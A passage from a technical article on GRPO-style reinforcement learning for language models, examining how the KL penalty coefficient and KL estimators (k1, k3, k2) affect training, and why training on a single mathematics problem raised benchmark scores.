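Such tokens do appear in large batches. The second-stage runs sampled 4,096 responses per batch, which at 5,400 tokens each would be about 22 million tokens. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001. The policy samples it about once in 10,000 opportunities, each time with a weight of about 1, so the average push per opportunity is 0.0001. However far the token's probability falls, this average cannot exceed β times its probability under the reference model. Rare tokens therefore mainly add occasional large pushes to training and are unlikely to have caused the steady return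 to the reference model.

### Comparisons with shorter responses

If the penalty on drift explains the Skywork-OR1 result, the same β should matter less when responses are short. For comparison, in *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 23,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, with batches of 128 prompts, eight responses per prompt and a learning rate of 0.000001. Their version of GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

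Training raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4% with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and to 54.0% without one. The penalty changed the gain of about 12 points by 0.6. The largest difference was on GSM-symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K-style problems with different numbers: the model scored 67.7% with the penalty and 69.7% without it.

After training, the model's responses averaged 763 tokens. At the same illustrative drift of 0.02 nats per token, the sequence-level divergence would be about 15 nats and the penalty about 0.015, roughly a tenth of the penalty in the Skywork-OR1 example. The two studies used different models and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

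The same calculation shows why β = 0.05 might hold back Gemma at rank 128. Before training, a similar Gemma model in the study by Han and colleagues wrote about 325 tokens per GSM8K answer. A drift of 0.02 nats per token would add up to 6.5 nats per answer, giving a penalty of 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.33. With a tenth of that drift, as at the lower ranks, the penalty would be 0.03.

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rewards. Removing the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.2 points when the reward also favoured short answers, but lowered it by 0.8 points with their own reward, which favours answers that depend closely on the question. They suggest that the direction of the effect shows which part of the reward dominates training, but differences this small could easily come from chance variation between runs.

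Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026), in *iGRPO*, also varied β. Their method samples several drafts for each problem, adds the best one to the prompt and trains the model on its attempts to improve on that draft. Their main runs had no penalty (β = 0), and the one on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 69.87%. In a separate sweep, β = 0.0001 gave the best average accuracy, 70.23%, and they describe the differences between settings as relatively small.

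| Comparison | Budget | β | KL divergence | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | 300 steps, batch size 32, learning rate 0.000005 | 0.05 or 0 | about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below | GSM8K averages within 1.5 points of each other |
| Full fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B-it | 300 steps | 0.05 or 0 | about ten times that of a rank-16 adapter | final reward 3.0 with the penalty, 0 without |
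| Skywork-OR1 ablation, 7 billion parameters, second stage | 256 prompts per batch, 16 responses each | 0.001 or 0 | fell towards zero with the penalty | AIME24 accuracy stalled with the penalty |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 500 steps, 128 prompts per batch, 8 responses each | 0.001 or 0 | — | from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty, 54.0% without |
| iGRPO sweep | learning rate 0.000001 in the main runs | 0 and several positive values | — | small differences |

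### Small changes without any penalty

The plain GRPO runs that Hatamizadeh and colleagues used as a baseline give more evidence about why small runs change models so little. These runs had no KL penalty (β = 0) and made one pass over the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight responses per problem, at most 4,096 tokens per response and a learning rate of 0.000001.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hardly improved. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 55.0% on AIME24, from 38.6% to 38.9% on AIME25 and from 92.8% to 93.3% on MATH500. The paper's table shows a gain of more than six points in the average over six benchmarks, but only because its average for the original model is too low. The individual scores imply an increase from 67.8% to 68.3%. OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, another model with extensive training in mathematics, gained only 0.2 points on average. Neither run used a KL penalty, so a penalty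 can't explain the small gains.

The same recipe raised the average score of Nemotron-H-8B-Base-8K, a general base model, from 29.7% to 41.1% and doubled its GSM8K accuracy from 41% to 82%. The training budget was therefore large enough to substantially change a model with more to learn from these problems.

Tied groups probably account for part of the difference. If a model solved every problem 93% of the time, 56% of its groups of eight would contain only correct answers and give no reward gradient. The proportion would be higher if some problems were easier than others and the average stayed the same. The 4,096-token limit would lower the proportion by cutting off some correct solutions, but it would also prevent the model from training on the long solutions that AIME problems often require.

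The same 7-billion-parameter distilled model improved far more in a longer run by He and colleagues, again without a KL penalty. It reached 69.2% on AIME24 after 2,700 steps. That run used 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, about 2.8 million responses in total, whereas one pass over MATH with eight responses per problem produces 60,000. The longer run also used harder problems and a limit of 16,000 tokens, so the number of steps explains only part of the larger improvement.

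Skywork-OR1 reports that making two or four updates per batch, instead of one, quickly reduced the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are. Accuracy then stopped improving consistently, even though β was 0. When nearly all the probability goes to a few continuations, the samples become more alike, so the next update has less to learn from. A lack of varied samples can therefore stall a run even without a penalty pulling the policy towards a reference model.

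A policy can also change a lot while its accuracy barely changes. In the plain GRPO run on the distilled model, Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured a fall in average entropy from 2.45 nats per token at the start to 0.60 after 10% of the training and 0.42 after 30%. It then stayed about the same. The model's choice of words had become much more predictable, but its average accuracy had risen by only half a point.

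### Coefficients in recent recipes

Published values of β vary widely. DeepSeekMath used 0.04 in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 a year later. Han and colleagues also used 0.001 in their main runs, as did Jayadas and colleagues for their small search agents in 2026. Rottman and colleagues took 0.05 as the conventional strength to test against. DAPO, Skywork-OR1, the main iGRPO runs and the 2026 recipes that Lambert lists used no KL penalty.

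Removing the penalty also saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every response. In the LoRA study by Rottman and colleagues, training took 5% to 11% less time on average without it. (Their text puts the saving at 7% to 20%, but those figures match the number of minutes saved.)

Recipes without a KL penalty often restrain the policy in other ways. Skywork-OR1 added a term that rewards entropy whenever entropy falls below 0.2 nats per token. DAPO kept clipping but raised its upper limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. These measures control how quickly the policy changes or how predictable it becomes, but they don't pull it back towards the original model, so it can keep drifting further away during a long training run.

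## A Comedy of Estimators: how the KL term is computed

Two recipes with the same β can restrain the policy very differently, because training software can compute the KL term in several ways. Computing the sequence-level divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of just ten tokens. Training software therefore estimates the divergence from sampled responses. The usual estimators need only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each sampled token.

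### k1 and k3

The simplest estimator, k1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), or −log ρ. Its expected value under the policy is the KL divergence by definition, so it is unbiased. But it is negative whenever the policy gives the sampled token less probability than the reference model does. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that even the final estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

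Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, derived k3 by adding ρ − 1 to k1. The average of ρ over the policy's samples is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3, like k1, is unbiased. k3 is never negative, because log ρ is at most ρ − 1, and it usually varies much less than k1.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with the same probabilities as in the refusal example:

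| Token | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.099 | 0.432 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.251 | 0.034 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.62 | 0.18 |

k3 is the better estimator for recording the divergence of a small run, because its advantage over k1 is greatest when the two distributions are close. Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, and that of k3 was 1.42 times. Estimating that divergence with a standard error of 10% would take about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value, so the choice of estimator made little difference.

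### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of a quantity doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. Let K(y) be an unbiased estimate computed from a sample y. The gradient of its average has two parts:

∇ Σ π(y) K(y) = Σ π(y) ∇K(y) + Σ π(y) K(y) ∇log π(y)

The sum with ∇K covers the change in the estimate for a fixed sample. The sum with ∇log π arises because changing the weights also changes which samples the policy produces.

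Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that common implementations compute only one of these parts. If a program puts K directly in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and returns only the sum containing ∇K. If the program instead subtracts K from the reward, K becomes a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π, so only the other sum remains.

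The k1 estimator works well in the reward but badly in the loss. Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's samples because the probabilities always sum to 1. The whole gradient of the divergence therefore comes from the term that the reward placement computes, and a k1 penalty in the loss adds only noise.

For k3 in the loss, the gradient for one sample is (1 − ρ) ∇log π. The 1 again averages zero, which leaves

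−Σ π · (π_ref/π) ∇log π = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The last step holds because only the policy's log-probabilities in KL(π_ref ‖ π) depend on the weights. This is the gradient of the forward divergence, while the training objective names the reverse one. (Some papers, including the one by Tang and Munos, swap the two names.)

Tang and Munos argue that this restraint is accidental. The expression −log ρ + λ(ρ − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the reverse divergence for any λ, but when it is used in the loss, its average gradient is λ times that of the forward divergence. The λ(ρ − 1) term, added only to reduce noise, therefore supplies the entire penalty, and doubling λ would double the restraint without changing the average KL estimate.

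In the two-token example, if a single weight sets the log-odds of token A, the gradient of the reverse divergence is 0.283. On average, k1 gives 0.283 in the reward and zero in the loss, while k3 gives 0.083 in the reward and 0.200 in the loss, where it is about 30% too small. The two k3 values sum to 0.283, so a program that used k3 in both places would recover the correct gradient.

When k3 is used only in the reward, it can even push a token's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose training has lowered the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.05. Then k3 is 0.307 for A and 0.001 for B, so the penalty subtracts more reward from A and lowers its probability further, when it should raise it back toward 0.10.

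The estimator k2, half the squared log-ratio, has the opposite problem to k3. In the example it gives 0.203 nats when the true divergence is 0.154, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating it in the loss gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for a single token. The open-source training library verl offers a hybrid, "k3+", which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes as having the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

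### What each direction penalises

The reverse divergence heavily penalises adopting responses that the reference model rarely gives, while the forward divergence heavily penalises abandoning responses that it often gives. If training lowers a behaviour's probability from 50% to one in a million, the forward divergence is 6.2 nats and the reverse divergence is only 0.69. The values are swapped if training raises the probability from one in a million to 50%.

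A forward KL penalty therefore preserves the variety of the reference model's responses but only weakly discourages new behaviour. This makes it less useful than a reverse KL penalty for stopping a policy from exploiting a reward model with unusual text.

Over a full response, k3 in the loss is only roughly a forward KL penalty. It compares the two models' next-token distributions after openings written by the policy, whereas the sequence-level forward divergence uses openings written by the reference model. If the policy stops using an opening, the penalty no longer measures how the models differ after it.

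When the KL term is in the loss, its gradient also omits the effect of each token on the divergence of later ones. Suppose an early token decides between two solution methods, and the policy has drifted 2 nats further on one of them. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward would subtract an extra 0.1 from the reward of responses that use the method with more drift, which discourages the early token that leads to it. With k3 in the loss, the later drift does not affect the early token's gradient.

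### Four configurations on the same task

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much these differences matter in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems with a 0-or-1 reward. They used batches of 256, five responses per prompt, at most 1,024 tokens per response and a learning rate of 0.000001. They used leave-one-out baselines instead of GRPO's standardised advantages, so β was in units of the original reward. They tried each configuration at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

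| Configuration | Average gradient in the two-token example | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.283 (correct) | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | 0.083 | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.200 | stable |

With k1 in the loss, the Llama model was stable only at β = 0.1. The Qwen model was unstable at β = 1 but stable at 0.05, where it performed much as it did without a penalty. These results fit a term that averages zero, since a larger β only amplifies its noise. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse seen with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The reversed sign for tokens that have become less likely is a plausible cause, because the penalty on such a token grows each time its probability falls.

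They then compared the two stable configurations after 250 steps on the Qwen model, and ran the same comparison on the Llama model. MATH500 and MATH², a set of harder problems, served as in-domain tests. The out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss by these relative margins:

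| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

(A relative margin of 19.1% would be the difference between scores of 50% and 59.6%.) The ranking, averaged over three seeds, was the same for both models, but the larger gain was out of domain for one and in domain for the other. The results therefore don't support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks.

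An additional 150-step experiment on the Qwen model at β = 0.1 is better evidence that gradient bias is responsible. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss corrects its gradient, and this did better than using k3 in the loss alone. It also gave the best out-of-domain results of the configurations tested, while k1 in the reward gave the best in-domain results.

Still, the same β may restrain the policy by different amounts in different configurations. Scores fell as β increased, so a configuration could have scored higher because it restrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues found a lower forward divergence with k3 in the loss, which fits this explanation but would also follow from penalising the forward direction. They say their measurements of divergence and entropy do not explain the performance gap. Comparing the configurations at equal reverse divergence would help distinguish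 the effect of a better gradient from that of a weaker penalty.

In a further test, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 15,000 generated CodeIO problems, in which the model predicts a program's output from its input or the reverse. The run without a KL penalty did better than all the runs with one (β = 0.1), which weakens the case for having a penalty at all.

*What Broke & Why* concludes from the gradient bias that k3 in the loss barely regularises at a reasonable β, and advises developers to put the penalty in the reward instead. The advice has some experimental support, but the paper exaggerates how weak the penalty is. In the runs by Shah and colleagues, raising β with k3 in the loss clearly reduced performance, which a negligible penalty could not do.

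### Stale samples

Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so some samples come from a policy that is several updates old. With these samples, even using k1 in the reward no longer gives an unbiased gradient of the sequence-level divergence.

The standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of the current to the old policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not the KL term, and gives a corrected version. The correction works token by token. The weight for a whole response is the product of its token weights, which can vary enormously when the response is long.

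Shah and colleagues tested the uncorrected configurations with stale samples. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for up to 350 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with β = 0.005. The runs used Dr. GRPO, batches of 512, 16 responses per prompt and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows older samples. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two configurations and without a penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again gave better final scores than k3 in the loss.

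A KL term can therefore be worth including when samples are stale, even at a small β and with a biased gradient. It may not help a small run that generates fresh samples before every update, and the CodeIO result suggests such a run can do better without the term.

### Where GRPO comes to rest

The forward gradient also changes the policy that GRPO would reach if training continued indefinitely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, looked for its stationary policies, meaning those that a further round of training would leave unchanged. Ignoring clipping and treating a whole response as one unit, they found that every response the policy still uses satisfies

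π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the response's expected standardised advantage when the rest of its group comes from the same policy. The exponentially tilted policy instead multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales.

When a(y)/β is small, 1/(1 − a(y)/β) and exp(a(y)/β) are almost equal, but they diverge quickly as its magnitude grows. At β = 0.04, a response with an expected advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its original probability under GRPO, while the exponential factor would be about one in 72 billion. The GRPO formula breaks down if a(y) reaches β, so no response in a stationary policy can have an expected advantage that large. Training would make such a response so common that its advantage over the rest of the group shrank.

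The case of two possible answers and groups of two can be solved exactly. If the two sampled answers differ, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. If the better answer has base rate p and final rate q, its expected advantage is 1 − q, the chance that the other sample is worse. Putting this into the stationary condition gives

q = ½ [ 1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp) ]

The table compares this rate with the tilted optimum:

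| Base rate | Tilted, β = 1 | GRPO, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.1 | GRPO, β = 0.1 | Tilted, β = 0.04 | GRPO, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 99.96% | 91% | above 99.99% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 10% | 99.6% | 90% | above 99.99% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 90% | above 99.99% | 96% |

The difference is most striking in the bottom row at β = 0.1, where the reverse penalty would hold the rare answer to 2.2% but GRPO's penalty lets it reach 90%. For common answers at low β, GRPO ends slightly lower than the tilted policy because its penalty makes it harder to remove the last of the worse answers. Vojnovic and Yun prove that q is at least 1 − β for any nonzero base rate.

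If the rewards are noisy, β in the formula becomes β/γ, where γ is the probability that the better answer wins a comparison minus the probability that it loses. If the better answer wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40%, γ is 0.2, so β = 0.04 acts like 0.2 and a better answer with a base rate of 10% ends at 82%. In very large groups with a clear difference in expected reward, the lower limit on the better answer's final probability is 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% at β = 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun also show that weighting the KL term by the ratio of the current to the old policy restores an exponential form.

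### The error close to the reference model

A small run usually ends long before it reaches a stationary policy, and the direction of the KL divergence matters much less near the reference model. Schulman explains that both directions reduce to the same quadratic function to second order in the change of the weights, so their gradients also agree at first.

When a behaviour with a base rate of 10% has reached 11%, k3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.0100 with respect to the behaviour's log-odds, close to the correct 0.0104. At 30%, k3 gives 0.200 and the correct gradient is 0.283, so GRPO's penalty is too weak. At 90%, the gradients are 0.80 and 0.40, so the penalty is too strong.

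A low overall divergence doesn't ensure that the two directions of KL restrain every behaviour similarly, because they start to differ at a lower divergence when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour's rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the reverse divergence can be as low as 0.014 nats, but k3 in the loss gives only about 40% of the correct restraint.

Tang and Munos observed both situations in experiments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH problems with four samples per gradient estimate. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. These two models began far apart, and k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.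 Gradients that included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

The agreement on MATH is consistent with the gaps that Shah and colleagues measured. Their smallest β in the MATH comparison was 50 times as large, which gives any error in the KL gradient more weight relative to the reward.

In a short GRPO run, the forward gradient is therefore an unlikely explanation for a small change in a common behaviour, because the error is a small fraction of a KL term that is much weaker than the reward. The other two faulty configurations are more misleading in such a run. k1 in the loss applies no restraint on average, and with k3 in the reward the forward and reverse gradients almost cancel near the reference model. At a rate of 11% in the example, k3 in the reward gives about 0.0004 instead of 0.0104. A run with either configuration may show β = 0.05 and a low KL divergence,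 even though the penalty did almost nothing to keep the divergence low.

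## Training on a single example

Most of the runs described so far trained on thousands of problems, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. The model's accuracy on MATH500 doubled, reaching about the same level as training on 1,209 problems. Although it used only one problem, the run lasted up to 2,000 steps and sampled about two million answers.

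### One problem, two million answers

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extensive pretraining on mathematics. To choose a problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on a pool of 1,209 problems, then ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied from one pass to the next. They therefore used the whole pool to choose one example, although many other problems later turned out to work nearly as well.

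The top-ranked problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8, so training rewards 12.8. The untrained model could already do nearly all of the calculation. Of its 128 answers, 57.8% were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8.

Training used GRPO with β = 0.001, a learning rate of 0.000001 and eight gradient updates per step. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight answers per copy, or 1,024 answers. If each copy formed its own group, about 40% of the groups contained a rewarded answer at the start (1 − 0.937⁸). Over 2,000 steps, the run made 16,000 updates and generated 2,048,000 answers, about 34 times as many as one pass over the MATH training problems with eight answers each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using one example saves no computation and may require more.

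Accuracy on the sail problem rose to nearly 100% within 100 steps. The table shows test accuracy, including on two sets of school science questions (ARC).

| Training data | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% | 48.0% | 30.2% |
| Sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| A geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
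| Both problems | 74.8% | 36.6% | 52.1% | 32.4% |
| All 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 29.9% |

Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the six mathematics tests. This inflates the scores of every trained model, so differences of about a point between them mean little, but it cannot explain a gain of 37 points.

Other models gained less from one example. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average across six tests from 17.5% to 19.0%, while training on the full pool raised it to 19.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 49.1% with the full pool. With one problem, its performance began to decline after about 100 steps, while runs with 4 or 16 problems kept improving for longer.

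### Most of the gain came in 60 steps

Wang and colleagues also tested several stages of the sail run on MATH500. They counted the responses that put a final answer in a box, as instructed in the prompt.

| Step | Answers sampled | Gradient updates | MATH500 | Responses with a boxed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 20,480 | 160 | 53.8% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 61,440 | 480 | 69.8% | 97.4% |
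| 500 | 512,000 | 4,000 | 70.4% | 96.6% |
| 1,300 | 1,331,200 | 10,400 | 72.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 1,904,640 | 14,880 | 74.0% | 94.2% |

Nearly nine tenths of the gain came in the first 60 steps, which used about as many answers as one pass over MATH. The next 1,800 steps added 4.2 points. With a different problem, on number theory, the best MATH500 score was 64.0%, reached at step 20. A run with little data and few steps can therefore change a model's test accuracy by 28 points, even with a KL penalty.

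Training for only a few steps limits how far the weights can move, while training on only a few problems limits which skills the reward can act on directly.

### What each loss term contributed

The loss had four terms. Besides the policy gradient and the KL penalty, it included weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, and an entropy term that encourages more varied token choices. Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem with different combinations:

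| Terms included | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Policy gradient | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| All four | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Policy gradient, entropy | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| Weight decay, KL | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropy | 63.4% | 8.8% |

(The score with no terms is above 36.0% mainly because the training software saves the model at a different numerical precision.)

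The policy gradient alone produced most of the improvement. Adding the KL penalty lowered MATH500 accuracy by 0.6 points, and removing both the penalty and weight decay from the full loss raised it by 0.8. Elsewhere the paper reports a different accuracy, 74.0%, for what appears to be the same full loss, so these effects are no larger than the variation between runs, and the penalty had no clear effect on the gain.

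The paper gives no KL measurements, but the divergence on the sail problem must have been large, because raising the probability of the rewarded answer from 6.3% to 99% requires at least 2.7 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that divergence is only 0.0027.

After about 1,400 steps, the model's answers to the sail problem turned into long multilingual nonsense with a correct calculation mixed in. The KL penalty did not prevent this, even though the reference model would almost never write such text. k3 pushes only weakly against such text when used in the loss, and the entropy term, whose coefficient was the same size as β, may have offset that push. Answers to test questions remained readable and accurate, so KL divergence measured on the training problem would have greatly exaggerated the change on other prompts.

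### Gains after the problem is solved

Test accuracy kept rising long after the model had learned the training problem. The six-test average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem.

Wang and colleagues attribute the continued gains to the entropy term. It makes the model vary its answers and occasionally get one wrong, so some groups still give a reward gradient. At 99.5% accuracy, about 4% of groups of eight answers would contain an error, or about five of the 128 groups in each step. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the policy gradient did not fall to zero after step 100.

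Without the entropy term, test performance improved little after step 150. Adding the term raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling the training answers more randomly raised it by another 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy term leads the model to try new ways of writing solutions, while the reward penalises those that make it fail on the training problem it has already solved. They leave this hypothesis for later work.

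The pattern resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. But grokking usually depends strongly on weight decay, which made no clear difference here.

### Abilities the base model already had

Wang and colleagues conclude that the run mostly drew out reasoning ability that the base model already had. A single problem contains very little new information, especially if the model can nearly solve it. Most of the other problems they tried also raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer and a problem so hard that the model almost never received a reward. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics improved performance in all the others, sometimes by more than in its own.

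A prompt can produce much of the same improvement as training. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution before each test question, the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% with no change to its weights. Training on the problem gave 79.2%. In slides for a conference talk on the paper, Wang cautions that the prompt did not help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same way. The geometry problem worked well for training but made results worse when used as a prompt.

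The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 73.4% on MATH500 before this training, and training on the sail problem raised its score only to 74.6%. Training the base model on one problem had brought it to about the level that the developers' post-training had reached.

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. In its experiments, the success rate of each reasoning pattern often stayed about the same during training, while the model came to use the more successful patterns more often. One problem could be enough to cause that shift. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that, in a controlled setting with sparse rewards, training could not teach behaviour that the base model did not already sample.

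The content of the reward still matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with 4, which the base model sometimes gave, the model learned to produce it and scored 57.0% on MATH500, lower than when trained with the entropy term alone. Reducing the sail problem to its final step, the cube root, lowered the average across the six tests from 35.0% to 30.0%.

### Learning to finish an answer

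Much of the improvement came from learning to give an answer in a form the checker could read. When Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong, MATH500 accuracy rose to 65.4% and the six-test average to 29.2%. This reward therefore produced 80% of the MATH500 gain and two thirds of the gain in the average.

Format matters so much here because about 40% of the base model's MATH500 responses ended in endless repetition. A second language model judged the base model's responses and found correct answers about as often as the automatic checker did, so responses marked wrong usually contained no correct answer, rather than a correct one outside the required box.

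Format does not explain all of the improvement. At most 60% of the boxed answers were correct before training, compared with at least 69% at step 60 and 72% at step 1,860. The model had also begun to finish problems that it previously left unfinished, which were probably harder.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only about 2% of responses were repetitive, so there was less repetition to fix. Training on the sail problem raised its MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 45.8%. Ten steps with only the entropy term raised it to 47.8%, so these results don't show that the reward itself helped this model.

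Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Wang and colleagues, and argue that most of them understate how well the original models perform. In several cases, the original model did better than the trained one when tested properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0% on MATH500 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, 69% without a prompt template in the study by Liu and colleagues, and 75.4% with the sail problem in the prompt. Training on that problem gained about 28 points over the 51.0% baseline, but only about 4 over the 75.4% baseline. Wang and colleagues suggest that future studies may need a format reward, or the strongest available prompt, as a baseline.

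Chandak and colleagues also quote results from *Spurious Rewards*, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.4 points on MATH500 after training on one example, 28.8 with correct rewards on the full data and 21.4 with random rewards. Most of the one-example gain was therefore possible without any information about which answers were right.

### Where one example was not enough

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the result extends beyond Qwen models and mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, using one mathematics problem for the mathematics tests and one logic puzzle for the other tests. They do not report β, though DAPO normally has no KL penalty. SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and the last four rows show parts of KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning that needs little prior knowledge.

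| Test | Qwen: before | One example | Full data | Llama: before | One example | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Counterfactual | 17.2% | 38.4% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Logic | 8.0% | 8.0% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
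| Puzzle | 0.8% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 15.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on one example is enough only when the model is already good at the task. They judge this by pass@k because average accuracy can be misleading. For example, Qwen started with only 17.2% accuracy on Counterfactual but often found a correct answer within several attempts.

Training on the full data for the same 300 steps raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 41 points, so neither a shortage of steps nor a KL penalty common to both runs can explain why training on one puzzle failed. But the selected puzzle is a poor test of whether one example is enough, because Qwen never solved it during training and so never received a reward.

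This also casts doubt on one of the successes. Qwen's Operation score rose by 42 points in the run on that puzzle, but every answer scored zero, so the reward can't have caused the increase. One possible explanation is that the researchers tested the model differently before and after training.

Wu and colleagues then ran a better test with two easier puzzles. Out of 16 initial attempts at each, Qwen solved one puzzle five times and the other once. Both models learned to solve their training puzzles within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. Training on a single mathematics problem may help more widely because many mathematics answers share a format and style of reasoning that Qwen had already learned.

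### Questions the model may have seen before

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 60% of each MATH500 question. Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers. Training on one example could have the same effect. This would be compatible with format learning, since a model that has memorised an answer still has to stop repeating itself and write the answer down.

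Wu and colleagues argue that contamination is not necessary for improvement, because both models improved on the Operation and Counterfactual questions even though neither could complete any of them. Qwen's improvement without any reward weakens this argument. Wang also accepts that contamination occurs but maintains that it does not overturn the one-example result.

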